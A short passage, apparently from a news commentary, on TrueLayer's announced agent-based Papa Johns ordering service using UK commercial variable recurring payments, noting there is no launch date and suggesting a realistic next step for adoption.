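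Most UK customers could not yet have used the service. TrueLayer's announcement gives no launch date, and commercial VRPs were probably not yet open to ordinary online shops. Simoneschi said, "Today it's pizza. Tomorrow it's everything else", but a more realistic next step would be to let Papa Johns' regular customers at Lloyds and NatWest link their accounts, and to see how many use the agent again after the first order.
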